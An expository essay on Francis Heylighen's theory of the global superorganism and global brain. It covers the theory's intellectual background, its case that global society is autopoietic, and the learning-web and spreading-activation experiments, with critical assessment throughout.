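# Francis Heylighen's theory of the global superorganism

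## Society as an organism: the background to Heylighen's theory

Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, argues that humanity and its technology are growing together into a single living system, which he calls the global superorganism. People are its cells, transport carries materials around it as blood does, and the network of people and computers is developing into its nervous system, the "global brain". *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) is the fullest statement of the theory. In it, he expected most of the developments he described, including an automated network for delivering goods and a web that learns by itself, to happen within ten to twenty years.

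### Heylighen and the Principia Cybernetica Project

Cybernetics is the study of how systems, from animals to economies, use information to control what they do. Heylighen came to it from physics. Born near Brussels in 1960, he took a degree in mathematical physics at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in 1982 and a doctorate in 1987, according to Principia Cybernetica's *F. Heylighen*. He worked first on the foundations of quantum mechanics and relativity, then on how complex organisation arises by itself. He is now a professor at the same university. On his page there, *Francis Heylighen*, he mentions some 200 publications, on subjects as different as linguistics and the measurement of happiness.

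Much of the theory grew out of the Principia Cybernetica Project. Valentin Turchin, a computer scientist and Soviet dissident who had moved to the United States, started it with the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn in 1989, and Heylighen joined them a year later. Heylighen (2000) explains in *Foundations and Methodology for an Evolutionary World View* that they wanted an integrated philosophy based on evolution, self-organisation and cybernetics. They planned to write it collaboratively on a website, which opened in 1993. According to *The Principia Cybernetica Project*, an account on the website of the mathematician Ben Goertzel, the founders thought that understanding the new technologies required using them to think. They also expected the internet to become a global brain and philosophy to be one of its early tasks.

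In 1996 Heylighen and Goertzel set up the Global Brain Group, a discussion forum that most of the active writers on the subject joined. Heylighen says the older project has been "essentially dormant" since Turchin died.

### When Heylighen made his forecasts

The publication date of Heylighen's paper is a little misleading for anyone checking his forecasts. The paper appeared in *Social Evolution & History* in March 2007, but an earlier version had been on the web for years, labelled as a submission to a different journal, the *Journal of Social and Evolutionary Systems*. Heylighen was pointing readers to that version by April 2003, in Principia Cybernetica's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*.

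The draft of *The Global Superorganism* dates from about 2000. Heylighen put it under that year in an old list of his papers, *Scientific Publications Francis Heylighen*, and in the draft he cites nothing later than 2000 except two articles then in press. In *The superorganism*, a web page dated 3 March, Heylighen (2000) also asks readers whether they would rather be a termite, which lives in a colony, or a cockroach, which does not. The same question appears in the draft in almost the same words.

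The forecast is identical in both versions, down to the slip in "the next 10 to 20 year". The developments were due between 2010 and 2020 if counted from the draft, or between 2017 and 2027 if counted from publication. The later window seems fairer, because Heylighen updated other passages before publication and could have changed the forecast too. He replaced a reference to the European Union still struggling to create a common currency with one to some countries refusing to join the euro, and changed "Iraq" to "Iraq under Saddam Hussein". He allowed much longer for the superorganism itself, which he thought everybody would be able to recognise "by the next half century".

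### Organicists, encyclopedists and emergentists

In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen (2011) sorts his predecessors by what they thought a global brain would be. Organicists saw it as a social organism, encyclopedists as a universal system of knowledge, and emergentists as a new level of consciousness.

Organicism is the oldest of these traditions. Heylighen follows the biologist Gregory Stock in tracing it back at least to Aristotle, but its leading exponent was the British philosopher Herbert Spencer, who based his *Principles of Sociology* (1876–1896) on the postulate that "society is an organism". Spencer argued that societies, like animals, become more complex as they grow, that their parts come to depend more and more on one another, and that the whole far outlives the parts. The "cardinal difference", for Spencer, was that an animal's consciousness is concentrated in a small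 part of its body, while in a society consciousness is spread through all the members. He thought that no one part of a society could become the organ of thought because the members are physically separate.

Heylighen's explanation is that Spencer lacked the concept of a global information network, so the closest thing to a brain he could find in society was its government and democratic institutions. This reply matters because if separate bodies cannot share an organ of thought, the global brain is only a figure of speech, however fast the connections between them become.

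Auguste Comte and Émile Durkheim, two founders of sociology, also drew on the comparison, and it was popular around 1900. Sociologists then dropped it, partly for political reasons. A theory that assigns everyone a function can justify whatever order exists. Heylighen retells the story of Menenius Agrippa, the Roman consul who pacified the plebeians by arguing that the hands should not rebel against the other organs, since the whole body would perish. Sociologists after Marx wanted to know how societies change and how the oppressed free themselves, so they studied conflict, which organicists had little to say about. Advocates of free markets disliked the comparison too, because seeing individuals as cells in a collective reminded them of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. In the 2007 paper, Heylighen also concedes the scientific objection that the older organicists' static hierarchy and rigid division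 of labour are a poor guide to a society that changes fast.

Heylighen answers that biologists now describe organisms as self-organising systems in which most processes run without central direction, so comparing society to an organism no longer implies a chain of command. This answers the complaint about rigidity fairly well, but the complaint about conflict less so. He grants that humans, unlike social insects, are "genetically ambivalent" about group life, and in 1995 he and the social scientist Donald Campbell had concluded that humanity did not yet qualify as a superorganism.

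Encyclopedists wanted a record of all human knowledge that anyone could consult. Heylighen's history of them runs from Diderot and d'Alembert's *Encyclopédie* (1751–1772) to Wikipedia. It includes Paul Otlet, a Belgian pioneer of information science who in 1935 imagined people reading any passage on a screen from an armchair, and the novelist H. G. Wells, who in 1938 proposed a permanent "world brain" that he hoped would lead to peace. Heylighen thinks Wikipedia comes close to what Otlet and Wells had in mind, but he doesn't count it as a brain because it doesn't act on its own. He also thinks encyclopedists put too much faith in rational planning and underestimate how hard it is to unify knowledge that keeps changing and depends on context.

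The best-known emergentist is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest. Teilhard held that complexity and consciousness increase together during evolution. He thought the biosphere would be followed by the "noosphere", a planetary network of thought and communication in which human minds would unite. The Vatican suppressed these views, and his major works came out only after his death in 1955. Peter Russell, a British physicist interested in Eastern religions, updated this vision in 1982 and coined the term "global brain".

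Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress also argued that a brain has about 10 billion neurons, the Earth will soon have about 10 billion people, and a system of that size should jump to a new level of organisation once its parts communicate fast enough. Heylighen shares their conclusion but rejects this argument. He points out that the consensus figure for the brain had risen to 100 billion neurons, and that a coincidence of numbers doesn't explain how or why a new level would form.

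Organicism had meanwhile revived outside sociology. The futurologist Joël de Rosnay proposed looking at society through a "macroscope", a conceptual tool for following flows of matter, energy and information through the whole, and he gave the name "cybiont" to the planetary organism he saw through it. In *Metaman* (1993), a popular and optimistic account, Stock compared the spread of railways and communication lines to the growth of arteries and nerves. Heylighen objects that this literature stays mostly at the level of metaphor, pointing out analogies without explaining the mechanisms.

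Heylighen found a mechanism in Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), whose title is a tribute to Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*. Turchin predicted that humans would one day form a global "superbeing" by connecting their nervous systems directly. Heylighen drew less on this prediction than on the general account of evolution behind it.

### The vocabulary of the theory

A **superorganism** is a living system whose parts are themselves organisms. The usual example is an ant colony. According to Principia Cybernetica's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, a single ant's behaviour makes sense only in relation to the colony's survival. Heylighen thinks people are less tightly bound than ants, and he places human society closer to sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can live either alone or together.

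**Autopoiesis**, from the Greek for self-production, is a term introduced by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, as a living cell makes and recycles its own molecules. Heylighen defines life by autopoiesis rather than reproduction. He gives the example of a childless aunt, who is clearly alive although she can no longer have children. A computer virus copies itself but is not alive. This definition helps his case for treating society as an organism, because societies rarely reproduce and a definition based on reproduction would exclude most of them.

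**Feedback control** keeps a quantity near a preferred value by counteracting deviations from it. When a person's temperature drifts away from about 36.5 degrees Celsius, the body sweats or shivers to bring it back. Cyberneticists call this negative feedback. The control can be spread over the whole system, with no single part directing it.

Turchin uses the term **metasystem transition** for the evolution of a new level of control over previously independent systems. Such a transition produced the human body, whose cells work under the direction of nerves and hormones but descend from single cells that lived independently.

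Turchin described the evolution of animals and humans as a sequence of these transitions. At each step, something that was fixed at the step before becomes variable and comes under control:

1. Control of position is *motion*. The animal can change where it is.
2. Control of motion is *irritability*. Movement becomes a response to simple sensations.
3. Control of irritability is *reflex*. Several sensations and responses combine into one coordinated but rigid routine.
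4. Control of reflex is *association*. The animal learns from experience to connect new stimuli with new actions.
5. Control of association is *thought*. Reasoning with symbols produces new routines that nobody has had to learn by trial.
6. Control of thought is *culture*. The symbols and concepts themselves change, through cultural evolution.

Heylighen uses the idea of a metasystem transition in two ways. He compares people joining into a global society to cells joining into a body, and he compares an internet that begins to learn and solve problems to a nervous system advancing from reflex to association and thought. These are separate processes, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A network might become very intelligent while the people on it stayed as independent as before. Heylighen recognized this on the Principia Cybernetica site, where he left open whether the transition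 would fuse humanity into one "super-being" or merely enhance individuals, producing many "meta-beings".

The number of steps varies between accounts. According to the abstract in his list of papers, Heylighen reworked the scheme in a 1995 article into eleven transitions, beginning with mechanical motion and including the origin of life and sexuality. This flexibility is harmless when classifying the past, but it is more of a problem for claims that the next transition is under way, because it leaves unclear what would count as a transition.

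### Two claims about society

In the introduction to his 2007 paper, Heylighen makes two claims, a few lines apart, that are easy to confuse with each other.

Heylighen's weaker claim is about usefulness. He writes that the issue is "not so much whether human society is a superorganism in the strict sense" as how far it helps to model society *as if* it were an organism. He calls this the "collective stance", a term from the computer scientist Brian Gaines for treating a group as if it were an individual. People do this all the time, for example when they explain a price cut by what the company wants, and they needn't believe that the company has a mind.

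Heylighen then makes the stronger, literal claim that societies and biological organisms are both special cases of "a more general category" of living, or autopoietic, systems. This is a classification, like grouping whales and bats together as mammals, and it is right or wrong depending on how the category is defined. An analogy, such as likening a whale to a fish, is good or bad depending on what someone wants to use it for.

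So the two claims need different evidence. The weaker one holds if the organism model explains or predicts more than the ordinary view of society as a complicated collection of interacting individuals. Heylighen accepts this test. He admits that most of the broad trends he describes would probably follow from a weaker, more general theory of globalisation. He rests the case for the organism model on its specific predictions, such as an immune system for computers, which he thinks the general theory could make only with ad hoc additions. His dated forecasts therefore bear mainly on the weaker claim. Their success or failure would not settle whether global society is alive in the sense of being an autopoietic system.

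One can also accept the stronger claim but find that it means less than it seems to. Heylighen calls society living "in the abstract sense", and a definition abstract enough to include the world economy may require few of the properties that readers associate with being alive. For example, it does not include feeling or purpose.

Heylighen has moved between the two claims over the years. On the Principia Cybernetica site he wrote that the superorganism "seems to turn from a metaphor into a reality", while in 2011 he introduced the global brain as "a metaphor" and then called for models that go beyond metaphor. The most charitable way to reconcile these statements is to treat being a superorganism as a matter of degree. He supports that reading in the 2007 paper, where he writes that global society "becomes more like a superorganism" as technology and globalisation advance. But to defend the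 stronger claim, he then needs a definition of life that a society can satisfy by degrees and some process that keeps pushing global society towards satisfying it.

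## Heylighen's case that global society is becoming a living system

Heylighen defines life as autopoiesis, or self-production, so he argues first that global society already produces itself and then that evolution keeps making it better at this.

### People and artefacts that make one another

Heylighen counts all of society's human members and all their artefacts, such as roads, books and computers, as its components. He also includes domesticated plants and animals, because people control how they reproduce. Each component comes from a combination of others. People use tools to make new tools, and parents raise children with the help of houses, hospitals and schools. A chain of production eventually returns to where it started, as when steel goes into machine tools that go into the next steelworks.

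Global society takes in ore and fuel and gives off waste and heat, so it is open to matter and energy. Heylighen still calls it organisationally closed, because every component is produced by other components in the same system. The environment supplies the raw material, while the knowledge of how to arrange it comes from within the system.

A country doesn't meet this condition because it imports machines, skilled people and ideas that are already organised. Companies and families depend on outsiders too. The suppliers are all inside the system only at the scale of the whole world, so Heylighen concludes that global society is the only properly autopoietic social system. He thinks this may explain why other theorists disagree about which social systems qualify.

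The argument is hard to fault for artefacts, but closure is a weak condition. Brown and Vittadello (2024) define it precisely in *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*. They draw each process as a point, with an arrow from one process to another if the second could not continue without the first. A system is closed if every point has at least one arrow coming in and one going out. They prove that every closed system contains a cycle, and that the smallest closed systems are cycles. A candle is closed in this sense because its flame melts the wax that fuels it, and tornadoes and the water cycle are closed too.

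A stricter version requires closure among constraints, the structures that channel a process, as blood vessels channel blood. Candles and tornadoes don't necessarily meet this requirement. Society probably does, since pipelines and roads channel its flows and other parts of the economy maintain them. Heylighen does not make this argument, but it would support his case better than closure alone.

### The missing boundary

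Besides closure, Maturana and Varela's 1980 definition requires the components to make the system "a concrete unity in the space in which they (the components) exist", as quoted in *Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory* (2010). A cell does this with its membrane. Varela later explained that the chemistry inside the cell produces the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemistry together. This is still the usual reading. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) also describes the system as producing its boundary from within.

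According to Heylighen, Maturana and Varela would restrict autopoiesis to biological organisms. This describes Varela's view fairly but simplifies Maturana's. Whitaker (1995), writing in an electronic newsletter on autopoiesis, reports that Maturana was for a time open to applying the idea outside biology. Varela would call social systems only "autonomous", his broader term for organisational closure. He objected that animal societies lack the kind of boundary autopoiesis requires, and that it was "very farfetched to describe social interactions in terms of production of components". By 1987 the two had compromised, treating societies as similar to organisms except that organisms leave their components very little autonomy and human societies leave theirs a great deal.

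Heylighen has a decent answer to Varela's point about production. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann had dealt with it by treating acts of communication, rather than people, as the components of society. Heylighen counts both people and their artefacts as components, so a car factory literally produces components of society. He has more difficulty with the boundary, and offers three replies.

One of Heylighen's arguments is that global society can rely on a boundary it did not make. The atmosphere shields it from cosmic rays and meteorites, and the Earth's crust shields it from the heat below. Similarly, a hermit crab lives in a shell that another animal made, and nobody thinks it less alive for that. But the crab also makes its own skin and cell membranes. The example shows that an organism can use protection it did not make, but not that it can do without a boundary of its own. Heylighen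 needs the second point, because society made neither the atmosphere nor the crust.

He also suggests taking the boundary less literally. An immune system separates insiders from outsiders by recognising and expelling whatever breaks the rules, including the body's own cancer cells, and society has police, courts and armies to do the same. This is a better reply, because society does produce these institutions. But they belong mostly to countries, which Heylighen has just said are not autopoietic. His list of external invaders even includes "foreign enemies", which a global society does not have.

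Finally, he proposes that autopoiesis comes in degrees, with a system being more autopoietic the more of its organisation it produces internally. Plants can live on air, water and minerals, but animals need fats, proteins and vitamins that are already organised, much as society needs timber and fossil fuels. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* rejects the idea of degrees because "half-closure is impossible". Heylighen knows that he is departing from the original concept, whose all-or-none character he calls both its greatest strength and its greatest weakness.

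Degrees of autopoiesis seem reasonable for something as messy as life, but they undermine Heylighen's reason for excluding countries, which was that their closure was only partial. If partial closure counts, a fairly self-sufficient country is somewhat autopoietic too, and global society is merely further along. He also gives no way to measure the degree, and even the direction of change depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Clément Vidal, a philosopher at Heylighen's university, would include the whole planet. As Vidal (2021) points out in *What is the Noosphere?*, fossil fuels then become a limited reserve inside the system rather than a supply from the environment, so an industrial society that looked dependent on outside organisation is instead consuming its own reserves.

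Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, apply autopoiesis to planets and suggest that the trend may even be in the opposite direction. In their scheme, a planet with a young technological civilisation is less self-sustaining than one with only a mature biosphere. They present this as a schematic picture and did not measure it.

Heylighen has since tried to make the concept more exact. With Evo Busseniers, he recast an autopoietic system as a network of reactions in *Modeling Autopoiesis and Cognition with Reaction Networks*. *Chemical Organization Theory as a General Modeling Framework for Self-Sustaining Systems* (Heylighen, Beigi and Veloz, 2024) reviews a version in which an "organisation" is a set of resources whose reactions add no new resource and lose no existing one. The world economy fits this definition awkwardly, because new products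 keep adding resources and burning oil uses one up. A modeller could avoid the problem by listing only broad categories such as "vehicles" and "energy", but then the result would depend largely on which categories the modeller chose.

On balance, the replies loosen the concept of autopoiesis more than they defend it. They describe a network that produces most of its own parts but not its own boundary, which Varela would have refused to call autopoietic. Theorists still disagree about whether such loosening is legitimate. Cadenas and Arnold (2018), in *The autopoiesis of social systems and its criticisms*, defend extending the concept to society, while a reply to them, *Does Social Systems Theory Need a General Theory of Autopoiesis?*, objects that it is unclear which concept of autopoiesis they mean. Another reply, *Autopoiesis Applies to Social Systems Only*, argues that a biological organism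 is itself a society of interacting components.

### Miller's list of functions

Heylighen describes the superorganism's internal workings using a scheme adapted from the systems theorist James Grier Miller. In *Living Systems* (1978), Miller listed the functions that he thought every living system performs, from a cell to a society. Heylighen groups the functions that process matter and energy as metabolism and assigns those that process information to the nervous system.

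| Function | Task | In an animal | In society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestor | Brings in matter and energy | Mouth and nose | Mines, harvests, oil pumps |
| Distributor | Carries materials around | Heart and blood vessels | Roads, railways, pipelines |
| Extruder | Gets rid of waste | Urinary tract, rectum, lungs | Sewers, dumps, chimneys |
| Sensor | Detects dangers and opportunities | Eyes, ears and other senses | Reporters, researchers, polls |
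| Associator | Learns which things go together | Changing links between neurons | Scientists and scholars |
| Decider | Selects an action | Higher brain functions | Governments, markets, voters |

Because these are functions rather than organs, an institution can perform several of them or share one with other institutions. Heylighen also replaces the functions at the end of Miller's list, which encode messages and send them out, with an "effector" that carries out decisions. He does this because he thinks information serves mainly to help a system correct deviations from its goals.

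The table is a useful checklist, but it can't show that society is alive. Miller also applied his scheme to organs and communities, which Heylighen would not call organisms because they aren't closed. Vidal uses the scheme to look for gaps, and finds that the planet has an excellent timer in its satellite navigation systems but largely lacks a decider, since no institution governs the whole. For Heylighen, though, a market can make decisions without a governing institution. Vidal also notes that money has no counterpart in biology.

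### Control without a controller

Heylighen draws on William Powers, who explained behaviour as negative feedback, in which an organism keeps acting to bring what it perceives close to a preferred state, or reference level. Powers used mathematical models to show that such a loop works well when it amplifies, so that a small deviation sets off a large correction.

Heylighen finds the same loop in a market. Demand is the reference level, and price reflects the gap between demand and supply. When a commodity runs short, its price rises, producers make more of it, and the price comes down again. A surplus has the opposite effect. Nobody directs this process; demand comes from all the consumers together and supply from all the producers.

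Some invented numbers, which come from neither Powers nor Heylighen, show what amplification does. Suppose a bad harvest leaves a market 10 units short. Call this disturbance d, and suppose producers add G units for every unit of shortage that remains. The remaining shortage equals d minus G times itself, which works out at

d / (1 + G).

With a gain (G) of 1, producers add 5 units and a shortage of 5 remains. With a gain of 9, they add 9 units and the remaining shortage is only 1.

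This assumes that producers react at once. If they react one period late, each deviation is d minus G times the previous one. With a gain of 2, a shortage of 10 is followed by a surplus of 10, a shortage of 30 and a surplus of 50. The market never settles at any gain of 1 or more, including the gain of 9 that worked well when producers reacted at once. Below 1, the swings die out but much of the shortage remains. Producers can do better by correcting gradually. If they raise supply each period by half of the remaining shortage, the shortage falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and on towards zero.

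A market can regulate itself without a controller, but whether a stronger reaction steadies it depends on the delay and on how producers adjust. An animal's reference levels serve its survival, whereas a market's reflect what people are able and willing to pay for, which may not be what keeps a society going. Heylighen accepts part of this objection, saying that markets produce speculative bubbles, fail to account for pollution, and need a government to correct them from outside.

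### How cooperation leads to specialisation

The second half of the case is about evolution. Heylighen starts with the problem that selfish individuals in a generous group benefit from the others' generosity, so natural selection should eliminate the generous. Close kinship solves this problem for ants. Returning favours works in small groups, but people in a large society often never meet again. Heylighen finds cultural conformity the most convincing explanation for humans. Once a norm of helping others has spread through a group, social pressure makes it hard to cheat, and groups with more helpful norms do better than their rivals.

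Cooperation makes it safe to specialise. Someone who lives near fruit trees can trade fruit for meat, as long as they can rely on the hunters to trade. Small initial advantages then grow. In a computer simulation by Brian Gaines, individuals who happened to do well at a task received more requests for it, became better at it and specialised further. This positive feedback makes everyone more dependent on everyone else.

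Heylighen relies on a mechanism he calls network selection. Every firm or institution takes inputs from some parts of the network and supplies outputs to others. If its product is poor or its needs are expensive, customers go elsewhere. Suppliers and users therefore keep adapting to one another, and the whole network becomes more efficient. New products also create openings for others. For example, winemaking leaves a huge surplus of grape seeds. Another company can extract medicinal compounds from them, and it then needs solvents and equipment of its own.

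Network selection is important to Heylighen's case because ordinary natural selection needs a population of competitors, and there is only one global society. Vidal raises this as an open problem and suggests letting alternative global futures compete in computer simulations. Heylighen can reply that the competition takes place among the society's parts. But selection among the parts rewards whatever their customers want, which doesn't ensure that the parts will form a whole that can maintain itself. Heylighen himself says that the network's adaptation to its outside environment affects the parts only indirectly.

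### Why he calls this a metasystem transition

Specialisation makes the parts of society more different, which Heylighen calls differentiation. Specialists rely on others for what they no longer do themselves, so the parts also become more tightly connected, which he calls integration. Better connections make further specialisation worthwhile, so the two processes speed each other up and turn a collection of similar units into a complex organisation. Heylighen believes that cells formed bodies in the same way, and he calls both changes metasystem transitions.

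A metasystem transition requires a new level of control, but differentiation and integration by themselves produce only dependence. Two countries can rely completely on each other's exports without anything controlling both. Heylighen therefore needs the market loop, shared norms or global institutions to provide the control, and the strength of this part of his case depends on his account of them. He also notes that people can change jobs, whereas a body's cells specialise early and permanently.

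### Doing more with less

Competition favours whoever gets more output from less input. Heylighen follows the inventor Buckminster Fuller in calling the resulting trend "ephemeralization". *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, a companion paper by Heylighen, gives rough figures for the speed of communication. A courier who took a month to deliver a letter transmitted about 0.03 bits per second. A telegraph transmitted about 3, and the best optical fibres when the paper was written carried billions.

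Heylighen describes the overall effect as a loss of friction, his word for whatever slows or weakens the movement of goods, people, money and information. Less friction lowers transaction costs between organisations, meaning the effort of finding suppliers, comparing them and agreeing contracts. Heylighen adopts the economist Oliver Williamson's idea that organisations exist to save these costs. When the costs fall, an organisation has less reason to do everything itself.

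Heylighen gives the example of a hospital that employs its own cleaners. Its managers are concerned with curing patients and have little time to look for better ways to mop floors. A specialised firm can clean many hospitals, share equipment among them and develop better methods. The hospital only has to specify which rooms need cleaning and to what standard.

Heylighen expects this pattern everywhere because of two laws from cybernetics. Under W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller needs at least as many possible responses as there are situations to handle. A hospital with ten departments, each of which can be in ten different conditions, has ten billion possible combinations, far too many for any manager to handle. If the managers check only whether each department is doing its job, there are 1,024. It is therefore better to leave the details to the people doing the work.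 Under Arvid Aulin's law of requisite hierarchy, the better the parts can control themselves, the fewer levels of supervision they need.

As technology makes everyone more capable, Heylighen expects hierarchies to flatten and some to turn into "heterarchies", networks in which nobody is subordinate. A cleaning firm, for example, serves many hospitals without being subordinate to any of them. But Aulin's law concerns how many levels an organisation *needs*, and organisations can keep more. Heylighen himself mentions bureaucracies' tendency to build an elaborate pecking order. He also expects global competition to cause mergers and, in some industries, worldwide monopolies, which would concentrate power even if each company had fewer layers of management.

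### The dangers of low friction

Heylighen warns that low friction also helps harmful things spread, such as drugs, weapons, infectious diseases and computer viruses. Low friction is most dangerous where there is positive feedback, as on a stock exchange, where selling triggers more selling. Some economists have proposed putting friction back, for instance by taxing international movements of capital.

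Heylighen thinks low friction also strengthens negative feedback, because small errors bring quicker and larger corrections. He suggests this may explain the low inflation and "surprisingly stable growth" of the internet economy. A global financial crisis began within months of publication, which weakens that evidence. Low friction also may not stabilize a market like the invented one above. Price signals now travel instantly, but a new mine or factory still takes years to build, so producers may react more strongly without reacting much sooner.

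Heylighen expects the dangers to lead to new controls in the long run, provided society avoids catastrophe in the short term. When animals evolved a circulatory system, microbes could also travel through the body more easily, and white blood cells evolved to deal with them. He sees a similar response in the growing importance of institutions such as the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization. But a need for control does not guarantee that anyone will meet it. Vidal observes that humanity still cannot stabilise the planet's temperature as warm-blooded animals stabilise their own.

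Low friction also makes chains of cause and effect longer. Heylighen compares them to a row of billiard balls, each hitting the next. On a rough surface the movement soon dies out, but on a smooth one it may carry on through a dozen balls. If each link passes on half of the effect, about a thousandth is left after ten links, but if each passes on nine-tenths, about a third is left. A poor harvest in one country can now affect production in a second, share prices in a third and jobs in a fourth.

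Every part of society therefore has to keep track of more events in more distant places. Organisations are caught unprepared when they miss something important, but if they try to follow everything, they get more information than they can interpret. Heylighen argues that this creates pressure for better ways to gather and process information, which for a superorganism means a better nervous system.

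## How the internet is supposed to become a brain

Heylighen believes the internet can become the better nervous system the superorganism needs. To do so, it has to change from a store of documents into a network that learns, thinks and chooses actions. In the 2007 paper, he compares this change to the evolution of animal brains, following the later steps of Turchin's sequence.

### From reflexes to thinking

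Heylighen placed the internet at the level of complex reflexes, where connections are fixed, but thought it was "on the verge" of learning, where connections change with experience. It already stored and carried information, and it had a few senses (webcams) and a few limbs (remotely controlled robot arms). Of the functions on Miller's list, it mainly lacked the associator, which learns which things go together, and the decider, which selects actions.

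The web could not yet learn because authors added all the links by hand. No author could know hundreds of millions of pages, so most of the useful links were missing. Search engines helped only partly, since they returned too many pages and missed those that used different words from the query.

The comparison with evolution identifies functions the network lacks, but it doesn't show that they are feasible. To argue that they are, Heylighen relies on specific mechanisms, some of which he helped to test.

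### Links that learn from readers

In neuroscience, Hebb's rule holds that neurons become more strongly connected when they are active in close succession. Heylighen applies it to the web by treating pages as neurons and reading as activity. If many people read page B soon after page A, the link from A to B should become stronger. A link that few people use should weaken and may eventually disappear.

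He developed this idea with Johan Bollen, a colleague at his university. They used three rules, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs* explains in plain terms:

- *Frequency* adds 1 to the link from A to B whenever someone goes from A to B.
- *Transitivity* adds 0.5 to the link from A to C when someone goes from A to B and then to C, which creates a shortcut.
- *Symmetry* adds 0.3 to the link from B back to A when someone goes from A to B.

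Suppose a reader goes from "dog" to "cat" to "mouse". The links from "dog" to "cat" and from "cat" to "mouse" each gain 1, and the shortcut from "dog" to "mouse" gains 0.5. The two return links gain 0.3 each.

Frequency can strengthen only the links that readers can already see. Transitivity and symmetry add new links, which become strong only if readers use them. Some of these new links are bad. For example, a reader who goes from "cat" to "mouse" to "cheese" creates a link from "cat" to "cheese", which should stay weak because few people will follow it.

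### The learning-web experiments

Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, tested the rules on a small web of the 150 most frequent English nouns. Each noun had its own page, which listed links to the other nouns in order of strength. The links started with small random strengths. Visitors saw the ten strongest links and could ask for more. They had to choose the word most related to the one at the top of the page, and their choice took them to the chosen word's page, with its own list.

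Volunteers from internet newsgroups and mailing lists took part in two runs in 1995. The symmetry rule operated only in the second. Bollen and Heylighen give the number of participants as over 600 per run, but they explain in a later paper on the same data, *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, that this is an estimate. They assume that each person followed about ten links and never came back. On that assumption, the 4,600 requests they list for the first run would have come from only about 460 people.

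Sensible links quickly replaced the random ones. In the second run, the strongest links from "mind" were at first to "table", "order" and "figure". After 600 selections across the whole network, the strongest links were to "thought" and "idea", and "knowledge" had joined them by 2,400. Most of the change in both networks happened within about 1,800 selections, partly because a bonus of 1 makes less difference to a link that already has a high total.

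Groups of related words formed too, although the rules dealt only with single links. One group contained "age", "century", "evening" and "week", and another contained "building", "office", "work" and "room". At least 6 of the 20 strongest links had received their first bonuses from transitivity or symmetry, so these new rules helped establish strong links.

The two runs produced fairly similar networks. Their groups of words overlapped by 76%, and the correlation between their link strengths was 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match. Bollen and Heylighen caution that two runs are too few to show that such networks reliably develop in the same way.

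The networks also learned unevenly. Words with many incoming links attracted more visitors, whose choices strengthened those links. In the first run, almost all paths ended up in one cluster of closely connected words, so the links of words outside it had little chance to develop. Symmetry reduced the problem by creating links that led back out of the cluster.

This effect is relevant to the objection that a learning web would reinforce conventional wisdom. Bollen and Heylighen reply that page authors' own links would stay in place, and that specialised pages attract specialist readers, who would create specialised links. The reply is reasonable for pages that specialists already visit, but the first run shows that a page can remain badly connected just because few people reach it.

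Bollen and Heylighen had no independent measure of what the participants associated with each word, so they wrote a program that browsed according to a known set of associations. They had it train 20 new networks for 3,000 selections each. The correlation between the networks averaged 0.79, and their correlation with the program's associations averaged 0.82.

The program's associations came from the two earlier networks, which looks circular. Bollen and Heylighen answer that any structured set would have worked, since they were testing whether a network could recover whatever associations guided its visitor. That answer seems right. But the simulation doesn't show that a learning web helps people find information, because nobody measured how quickly they found it.

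The experiments also made learning easier than it would be on the real web. The instructions, reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Adaptive Hypertext Experiment*, asked visitors to choose the most related word and avoid very personal associations. Ordinary readers click for many other reasons and often regret it. Bollen and Heylighen suggest strengthening a link only if the reader stays on the new page long enough.

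### Thinking as spreading activation

Once a network has learned associations, Heylighen wants to use them to solve problems through spreading activation. A query activates a few concepts, and each passes activity to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links, which the neighbours then pass on in turn. In Heylighen and Bollen's *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996), a concept's activity is the sum of what reaches it through all its links, and the process stops when it produces a satisfactory answer or the activity becomes too weak.

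The 150-noun web could answer simple queries in this way. In the 2007 paper, Heylighen reports that activating "building", "work" and "paper" brought up "office" as the most relevant concept.

Some invented link strengths show how this could happen. Suppose each of the three words starts with an activity of 1:

| From | To "office" | To "library" |
|---|---|---|
| "building" | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| "work" | 0.6 | 0.1 |
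| "paper" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.0 |

"Paper" alone would have led to "library", but the three words together lead to "office". The user doesn't have to know the right keyword, because several weakly related words can together lead to it.

Heylighen and Bollen imagine someone whose dog keeps licking the mirror. A search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" may find nothing. But activity could spread from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass", and so reach a page about animals that like to touch glass. Heylighen and Bollen call this thinking because it combines concepts that had no direct link.

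Spreading activation is a limited kind of thinking because it only finds pages that somebody has already written. Heylighen and Bollen promise answers only to questions "for which an answer somewhere exists". They leave the creation of new concepts and rules to a further level, which they call metarationality. At that level, a web might detect that most mirror-licking dogs in its records have the same nervous disease, and infer a symptom that nobody had described.

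### Judging what is valuable

A network that finds ten treatments for a cold still needs a way to judge which ones to take seriously. People usually rely on authority, such as a doctor's qualifications, but the web has too many sources for anyone to check them all. Heylighen points to PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published in 1998. It gives a page more authority if other authoritative pages link to it.

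The definition sounds circular, but a computer can solve it by repeated calculation. Take an invented web of three pages, in which A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Each page divides its authority equally among the pages it links to. If the total is 1, the scores settle at

A = 0.4, B = 0.2, C = 0.4.

A and C score the same, even though A has one incoming link and C has two, because C passes all its authority to A. The real algorithm also gives every page a small basic share. HITS, a related method by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, calculates authority within a particular subject, such as respiratory diseases.

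Heylighen thinks these methods combine many people's judgements of free things into one value, as prices do for goods. He adds that an average is a poor guide to matters of taste, so collaborative filtering recommends what people with similar preferences have liked. If two people enjoy the same ten records and one of them also enjoys an eleventh, the system suggests it to the other.

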